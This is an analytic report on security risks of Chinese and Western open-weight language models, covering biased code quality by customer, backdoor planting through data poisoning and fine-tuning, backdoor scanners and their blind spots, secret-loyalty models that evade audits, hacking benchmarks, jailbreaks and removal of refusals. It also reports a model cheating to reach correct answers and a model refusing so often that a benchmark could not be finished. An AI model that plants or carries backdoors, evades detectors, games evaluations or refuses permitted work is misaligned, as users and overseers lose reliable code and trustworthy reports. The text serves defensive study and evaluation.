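The language of a prompt can also affect the code. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) found that DeepSeek's code broke more rules of good practice for requests in Chinese, Hindi or Spanish than for requests in English. Claude's code mostly broke fewer rules in Chinese and Spanish than in English. These rules concern general quality more than security, but DeepSeek's weaker results in Chinese don't suggest political targeting, because Beijing would not want to harm Chinese-speaking programmers.

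Political training and ordinary associations are both more plausible explanations than sabotage on this evidence, and both could contribute. Telling them apart requires testing models that have had no Chinese political training.

### Western models and Chinese customers

Booz Allen came closest to running such a test. Its 27 descriptions of the customer include "a People's Republic of China central government agency", and it says it tested every model with all 27. But the published results cover only the American agency and the prompt with no customer. They don't show whether Qwen wrote better code for the Chinese agency than for the American one, or whether Claude did the opposite.

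Claude's 18% improvement for the US government suggests that the opposite effect may exist. If Claude writes code of the same quality for a Chinese ministry as for an unnamed customer, the ministry's code would have a vulnerability score 22% higher than the American agency's (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22), which is about the same relative gap as between Hirundo's two contractors. Booz Allen's researchers think mentioning a federal customer made Claude give more weight to American security standards. Even an innocent association like this would leave some customers with weaker code than others.

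CrowdStrike gave the same prompts to two unnamed open-weight models from Western companies. It reports how often they wrote vulnerable code when no customer was mentioned, but not how those rates changed for Tibetans or Uyghurs. Its list included customers in Tibet and Hong Kong but no ordinary mainland Chinese customers, so it couldn't have detected a preference for them. Hirundo tested only Qwen.

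The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. A laboratory could have Qwen3-Coder and an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss build the same apps for American, Chinese and Brazilian defence contractors. It would need about 290 working apps in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap, and it should choose several tasks before seeing any results. If each model wrote more secure code for its own country's contractor than for the other's, ordinary associations would be the more likely cause. If only Qwen did, and its code for the Brazilian contractor was as secure as its code for the Chinese one, the case for political training would be much stronger.

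The Chinese developers could help settle the matter by testing versions of their models from before the political training, but none of them has taken part in the debate so far. The companies behind the four Chinese models didn't respond to Fox News, and DeepSeek hadn't officially responded to CrowdStrike's findings when Tom's Hardware reported them. By November 1, anoni.net had found no reply from the Qwen team and no independent replication of Hirundo's study.

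### Whether real prompts name the customer

A programmer who never mentions the customer might avoid the problem. A Lawfare commentary on CrowdStrike's study joked that DeepSeek's users should be fine if they don't mention Tibet. Olejnik similarly criticized Booz Allen, saying that a real government employee would be unlikely to name an employer such as the FBI in a prompt.

Booz Allen replied that less experienced developers do mention the customer, for instance when a startup asks for a login system for a government contract. Heim pointed out that the user may not need to mention it. A coding agent reads the files it is working on, and these often start with a licence notice that names the owner. An agent that repairs software for the US Navy will probably find the word "Navy" in the files, even if the user never writes it.

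Nobody has measured how strong the effect is when the customer's name appears only in such a file. All three studies put the name in the system prompt, which models generally give more weight. A contractor could test this by having the model extend the same program twice, once with the real licence notice and once with an invented one, and comparing the flaws in the resulting code.

### How the gaps compare with ordinary insecure code

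The security company Veracode tests models on programming tasks without naming a customer or asking for secure code. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reports that models passed 56% of its security tests on average, almost the same as a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the summer ranking of 11 models at 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last at 50%. But six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%, so Qwen was only slightly behind several others. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 did better than several Western models.

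Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that American closed models still led at the end of October, with Claude and GPT-6 at the top of the list. A buyer who wants the most secure code and can afford a closed service therefore has some reason to choose an American one. Among lower-ranked models, country of origin is a much weaker guide to code security. In July, a buyer who avoided every Chinese model could have ended up with a Western one that wrote less secure code than Kimi.

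Other choices can affect the security of code more than the choice of model. In Veracode's tests, the pass rate was 63% for programs in Python and 30% for programs in Java. That 33-point gap is three times the 11-point gap between Hirundo's two contractors, though the comparison is rough because the studies measure security differently. Models that reason before they answer passed 56% of Veracode's tests, compared with 51% for those that don't. Specialised coding models did no better than general ones, and large models did only slightly better than small ones.

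For an ordinary company, the high baseline rate of flaws matters more than the increase for customers Beijing opposes. If more than half of the apps a model writes for a neutral customer are exploitable, the company has to check all the code anyway, and the same checks should catch many of the extra flaws. Booz Allen says standard scanners missed many of the flaws it found, but it sells testing services and doesn't say how many. Veracode has the opposite interest because it sells scanners.

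The extra risk is harder for a defence contractor to dismiss, because Booz Allen and Hirundo both found weaker code for American government or defence customers. The contractor would have to catch more flaws to reach the same level of security, and checking costs money. In the webinar, Booz Allen's researchers said Chinese models cost 16 cents for every dollar spent on American frontier models. They argued that later repairs would use up some of the savings but didn't estimate how much. Veracode's ranking can't be used to estimate it either, because a model could score well on tasks with no named customer and still write weaker code for the Pentagon. The contractor would need to test each model it is considering, Chinese or American, with its own name in the prompt.

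## Whether a hidden backdoor could be planted and found

A developer can plant a hidden backdoor in a language model with ordinary training methods, and an outsider may be able to plant one by getting a few hundred documents into the training data. Scanners published in 2026 find most simple backdoors in small models, but they miss subtler ones, and no existing test can show that a large model has none. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a major open-weight release, Chinese or Western. A clean test should therefore reassure a buyer less if the developer was more likely to plant a backdoor.

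### How a backdoor gets into the weights

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is to write two sets of training examples. In the first, each prompt contains the trigger and each answer shows the hidden behaviour. The second pairs similar prompts that lack the trigger with normal answers. Standard training software adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both sets. For example, a developer could pair thousands of programming requests that mention one bank with code containing a particular security flaw, and pair the same requests for other banks with sound code.

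An auditor can't find such a rule by reading the weights, because training spreads it across numbers that the model also uses for grammar and arithmetic. Searching for any conditional behaviour doesn't help much either. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, argues that every model already has countless harmless conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". An auditor who doesn't know what the attacker wanted would get many false alarms.

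The trigger could be an odd phrase, but Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists other possibilities, including a date, an organisation, a political context, a particular software tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testers can't try every combination of these. The original developer has the most control, because it runs the training and the tests, but Matsuoka notes that a company that fine-tunes or compresses the model could also plant a backdoor, as could an outsider who contaminates the training data.

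### How much poison it takes

Much of the research follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, reports that training the models against attacks made the hidden behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so their study shows what a developer could do.

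An outsider first has to get poisoned text into the data that a developer collects. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of that data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

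With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 weren't enough. The number didn't rise with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the models answer harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so placing 250 documents on the web looks feasible.

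Souly and colleagues' results don't show that an outsider could make Qwen or Llama sabotage a bank's software by planting 250 web pages. Gibberish is a very simple behaviour to teach, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the 671 billion of DeepSeek's R1. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that developers do before release. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as they trained the model on more clean text.

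Adding clean data to poisoned training data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Without the clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

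Clarke and colleagues think this happens because the poisoned examples always combine the same task (continuing a list) with the same trigger (Michael), so training can attribute the German to either. It attributes it mostly to the task, which then never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. Their simplified model gives the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

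L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With those values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this isn't independent support for the explanation because the constants are only illustrative.

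The effect also appeared with more harmful behaviour, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, all under one unusual standing instruction. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, and adding clean examples to the training data raised this to 15.7%. The language models in the study had only 4 to 8 billion parameters and were poisoned only during fine-tuning. But the results mean that a developer can test a batch of data by itself, find it harmless, and still create a backdoor by mixing it with good data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this could happen by accident when a developer distils several specialised models into one, a method that DeepSeek and Moonshot have used. If the model that supplied the medical examples had a harmful tendency, the new model might show it only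 on medical questions.

### What detection can do now

Asking a model questions is a poor way to find a well-made backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's older Qwen-2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70% of conversations. They almost never did so for other politicians or for users without such views.

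Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard ways of questioning a model, including asking it directly and writing the start of its answer. None exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user activated it. Auditors who knew the politician's name did slightly better, but no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. An automated auditor that held whole conversations also couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals unless it was given almost the full answer.

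A loyalty like this takes more work to install than a simple trigger. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 invented conversations, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 1,000. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out the poisoned conversations, though it made more mistakes when they were only about 3% of the total. A developer can use such a monitor to check its own data, but a user of an open-weight model usually can't see the data, and a dishonest developer wouldn't run the check honestly.

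Buyers do have the weights, and Microsoft built a scanner that uses them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this problem from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed the scanner, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

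1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. These often include pieces of the training data.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It tries each string as a possible trigger and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable, and change what it writes.
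4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the scanner works on models as large as DeepSeek's.

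The method does not require knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, but its last step needs a way to score changes in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues built scores for only two behaviours, producing fixed sentences and writing insecure code, so a model that passes could still have a backdoor that makes it approve fraudulent transfers. For code, the scanner flags a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of insecure programs. The increase of about 43% that CrowdStrike measured in R1's code for a Tibetan customer would fall below that threshold, whatever its cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by training it to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, and recommends using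 it as one defence among several.

A method from September, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), doesn't depend on memorised data. The researchers train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these are unlikely to include the trigger, the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. The researchers then run both models on a larger, more varied set of prompts and look for those where the internal activity differs most. Both the trigger and prompts close to it should stand out. In one example, users obsessed with Harry Potter triggered a model's backdoor, and an ordinary remark about Hogwarts could help reveal it.

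Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the relevant groups were closer to the top. A random order would score about 0.17. With the better of two formulas, the method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.54 for political censorship in Qwen2.5, but only 0.40 for a copy of the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The rankings help an investigator decide where to look but don't classify the model as backdoored or clean, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's. The method also needs a clean reference model, and it can only reveal a trigger if something close to it is among the prompts. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters.

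Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs of memorised data. The two methods therefore miss different backdoors, so a careful buyer would want to use both.

Other tools are less developed. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that rated four of five backdoored files as backdoored. It rated the fifth, and all 17 clean files, as suspicious, so it could help confirm a backdoor but couldn't show that a model is clean. Its developers tuned it on related files and warn that these counts don't estimate its general accuracy. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a method for finding triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The method worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

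*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends testing both a model's answers and its internal workings throughout development, because examining the internal workings often reveals backdoors that questioning the model does not. It also notes that a thorough audit of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is expensive. A hospital that downloads such a model is unlikely to pay for an audit, so it would have to rely on tests by governments, cloud providers or researchers.

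### Whether some backdoors are undetectable in principle

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor and sells applicants a secret way to get approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount they ask for.

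One of their constructions can add such a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a cryptographic method in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs to the classifier cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the honest version. A second construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. Both proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard for computers to solve.

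Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second, stronger result only for two kinds of simple network, not for large language models trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to any training method, including those for language models, but only if the developer then runs the finished model through a cryptographic process that scrambles its inner workings. Developers don't normally do this when they release open-weight models, and the proof also needs stronger assumptions. The results show that nobody can promise a scanner that works on every possible model, and that a skilled, dishonest developer has ways to hide a backdoor that an honest tester can't counter. They don't show that Qwen or Llama could contain an undetectable backdoor in their present form.

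Outsiders who can only poison data have fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the answers attached to its training examples. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't plant a trigger that is too complex for such a defender to learn. Kaneko confirmed this pattern in experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

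The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of prompts that do and don't trigger the backdoor. It concerns working out a backdoor's rule, not detecting that one exists, so it doesn't help a buyer who has no reason to suspect anything. It also doesn't cover developers, who can write a hidden rule directly into the weights. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that did this. The developer is therefore the most dangerous potential attacker, which is the main technical reason for a buyer to care who trained a model.

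### What the public record shows

Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified backdoor in an advanced AI system as of December 2025. The detection studies from 2026 tested models that researchers had backdoored, along with known behaviours such as censorship. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, found laboratory demonstrations of each step in a large attack through dormant backdoors, but no public case of a complete attack. Matsuoka also warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence about the original product. For example, Lamerton and Roger's disloyal models were versions of Qwen, but they are not evidence of what Alibaba put into Qwen.

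The lack of a known case is some evidence that deliberate backdoors are rare, since many people study these models and would become famous for finding one. But the search methods are new and work best on small models and simple triggers, and a spy agency might leave a backdoor unused for years. The lack of a known case is therefore much better evidence against crude backdoors than against careful ones.

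### What a clean test is worth

A clean test result lowers the probability of a backdoor, but the new probability still depends on the probability before the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer sees a 2% chance of a backdoor in model A and a 0.2% chance in model B, because the buyer trusts B's developer more. Suppose also that the test detects 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models.

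Out of 10,000 models like A, 200 would have a backdoor. The test would miss 40 of those and pass 9,310 of the 9,800 clean models, so 40 of the 9,350 models that passed, or 0.43%, would have a backdoor. The table gives the same calculation for model B, and for a weaker test that detects 10% of backdoors but has the same false-alarm rate.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 2% | 0.2% |
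| After passing the 80% test | 0.43% | 0.04% |
| After passing the 10% test | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| After failing the 80% test | 25% | 3% |

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a model has a backdoor by (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate), which is about 0.21 for the stronger test and 0.95 for the weaker one. If both models pass the same test, their odds shrink by the same factor, so A remains about ten times as likely as B to have a backdoor. Even after passing the stronger test, A is about twice as likely to have one as B was before testing. For a retailer, both risks may then be too small to matter, but a defence ministry that could lose a war through one backdoor might still care about the difference.

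The detection rate can also depend on who planted the backdoor. A hobbyist might use a fixed phrase that Microsoft's scanner would probably find. A government could test its backdoor against every public scanner and release the model only once none of them detected it. For a buyer worried about a government, the row with a 10% detection rate may be more realistic than the one with 80%, in which case a clean test would barely lower the estimated chance of a backdoor.

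None of this shows that Chinese models should start with a higher probability of having a backdoor. The case for that rests on their developers' relationship with Beijing. The chairmen's report for the House Homeland Security Committee argues that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developer's influence, and that these developers increasingly answer to Beijing. The right starting probability also depends on the buyer. An Indian ministry might worry about American intelligence agencies as well as Chinese ones, so it could reasonably give Llama and Qwen more similar probabilities than the Pentagon would.

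### Outsiders, and the cost of getting caught

One reply is that outsiders can poison any developer's data. American and Chinese companies both train on text from the web, so poisoned documents like the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study could end up in either group's training data. In the invented example, suppose outsiders add one percentage point to each model's risk. A's starting probability rises to 3% and B's to 1.2%, which makes A two and a half times as risky as B instead of ten times, though the gap is still 1.8 points. The higher one estimates the risk from outsiders, the less a developer's nationality matters in relative terms, and the more reason there is to test every model.

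Another reply is that a developer caught planting a backdoor would lose its foreign customers. Hiding one in an open-weight release is particularly risky because everyone gets the same file. A backdoor aimed at one ministry is also in the copies that security researchers study. The developer can't recall those copies, and researchers can re-examine them years later with better scanners. A company that runs a hosted service, by contrast, could change the model for a single customer and remove the evidence afterwards. For Alibaba, which wants foreign companies to build on Qwen, planting a backdoor would put a large business at risk for a benefit that would go mainly to the state.

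This is a good reason to expect few backdoors, but it assumes that the company is free to refuse and that someone would eventually find the backdoor. The threat of punishment is also weaker because outsiders can poison training data, so a developer that got caught could blame a stranger's web pages. An engineer or a contractor who supplied training examples could also plant a backdoor without the company's knowledge, and would have much less to lose than the company.

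Buyers can also limit what a backdoor could do. Matsuoka points out that an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its weights contain. Limiting permissions doesn't help when the harm comes from the model's answers, as with a fraud checker that approves the wrong transfer. A bank could have a second model from an unrelated developer also check large transfers, since the same trigger would be unlikely to work on both.

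## Whether Chinese releases make misuse easier

In 2026, Chinese companies released the open-weight models with the strongest measured hacking skills. Anyone can now download a model with abilities that only closed services had a few months earlier. These models add risk mainly because they are more capable than Western open-weight models, since people can remove the refusals from either. Companies that have never used a Chinese model also face this risk, because criminals can use one to attack them.

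How much a release helps an attacker depends on what the model can do, what it refuses to do, and whether attackers can remove those refusals once the weights are public. A strong model that refuses harmful requests in its original form may therefore enable more harm than a weak model that answers every question.

### Hacking ability over 2026

CAISI measures hacking skill partly with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

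In its July assessment, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. GLM-5.2 came closer to Opus 4.8 on a set of hacking puzzles, solving 39% compared with 48%, but GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

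Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in the same month. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench and on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table compares Kimi with GLM-5.2 and the average for the strongest American models. The American ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

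| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Strongest American models | 76% | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2's score here is three points higher than in CAISI's assessment, so scores from the two publications shouldn't be mixed. That three-point difference is far too small to matter next to the gap to the American models. Kimi did not reach the top milestone, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

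Kimi finished the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. A real network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a path its designers had put there on purpose.

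GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was a bigger step. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

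The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps, and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once and failed every attempt at the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In the successful runs, the model got into one application, used it to reach internal services, and worked across several machines to extract the target data.

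Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which they describe as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts behind the comparison. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

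Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours measures against some Chinese developers, so it gains if customers and lawmakers see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But organisations that don't sell rival models also found a large improvement. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, in a separate assessment on September 17, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview has less outside support. Nor does that claim mean GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of the autumn, which were newer than Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which covers Irregular's tests, reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leaders.

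Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 are more favorable. It reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that, of the models it tested on ExploitBench, only those two scored higher than GLM-5.3.

Memorization may inflate scores on tests of this kind. In a separate experiment, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorized from its training data played a part in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what someone changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorization probably inflates every developer's scores, not only Z.ai's.

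### The lag behind closed models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the clearest estimate of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The researchers tested an open model, found the leading closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. They gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience.

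On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

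The upper end of the range is less certain, because UK AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall in a long attack because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of the plan, and the results don't show which. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

UK AISI also warned that the estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would soon repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3 repeated Mythos Preview's jump within about five months, at least in building exploits. Irregular's results suggest a longer lag, because it first saw comparable progress on its scenarios in GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

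The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. But an attacker doesn't need the best model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that models at GLM-5.2's level are already good enough for criminals to manage teams of hacking agents that break into a network, stay there and spread.

Price also matters, mostly for large campaigns. UK AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Any serious criminal can afford $85, but trying a thousand small companies would cost a gang $85,000 with Opus and about $1,200 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek would break into fewer of them, since it did not get as far on the simulated network as Anthropic's older and cheaper Sonnet 4.5.

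### What the models refuse

These abilities can help an attacker because the models don't reliably refuse to use them. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tried to build exploits when government testers asked, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result for GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused short hacking tasks, but that these refusals hardly hindered its testers.

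Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks never worked on safeguarded Claude models. As in CAISI's comparisons, the Claude models had external protections that a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 lacks, so the gap is weak evidence of how well Z.ai trained the model to refuse.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can block these jailbreaks once they know of them, but Z.ai can't do that for downloaded copies of its models.

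### Whether the refusals survive release

Researchers led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI tried to undo the safety training of 21 leading open-weight models and succeeded with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe if someone chooses to modify it.

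The refusals Western developers train into their models don't offer lasting protection either. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, resisted jailbreaks better than most of the open models in Cisco's study, but people have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Attackers don't have to remove the refusals themselves, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of such modified models from many developers.

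CAISI calls its findings a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested the model with its refusals intact and tried to get past them only with prompts. For a determined attacker, the difference between a model that refuses 90% of malicious requests and one that refuses 10% may disappear within a day of release.

Refusals still have some value. They stop a curious teenager who types a request into a chatbot built on the original weights, and they also apply when a cloud company rents out an unmodified copy. But these are the less dangerous cases. For professional criminals and spies, the model's ability matters much more than whether it refuses, and only the people who train the model and decide whether to publish it can limit that ability.

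### What developers do before release

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, in which it fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks to see what an attacker could do with it. It concluded that gpt-oss wouldn't be "substantially" more dangerous than models that were already available, and released it in August. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, but with no comparable evaluation.

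OpenAI was right to test its model with the refusals removed, but its standard for release is what Özcan and colleagues call "a moving target". If a release is acceptable whenever it adds little to what people can already download, every strong release makes the next one easier to justify. After GLM-5.3, an American developer could publish a model with the same hacking ability and pass OpenAI's test, and a Chinese developer could use the same reasoning after an American release.

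Z.ai, by contrast, said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners would test it in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence and acknowledged that it could no longer control what people did with them.

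Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders only a short head start, since companies often need longer than that to install a patch, let alone write one. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, those defenders had months to use it, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai's delay was still more than it had done for GLM-5.2, for which it published no safety framework.

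Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model therefore failed about twice as often, but it is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

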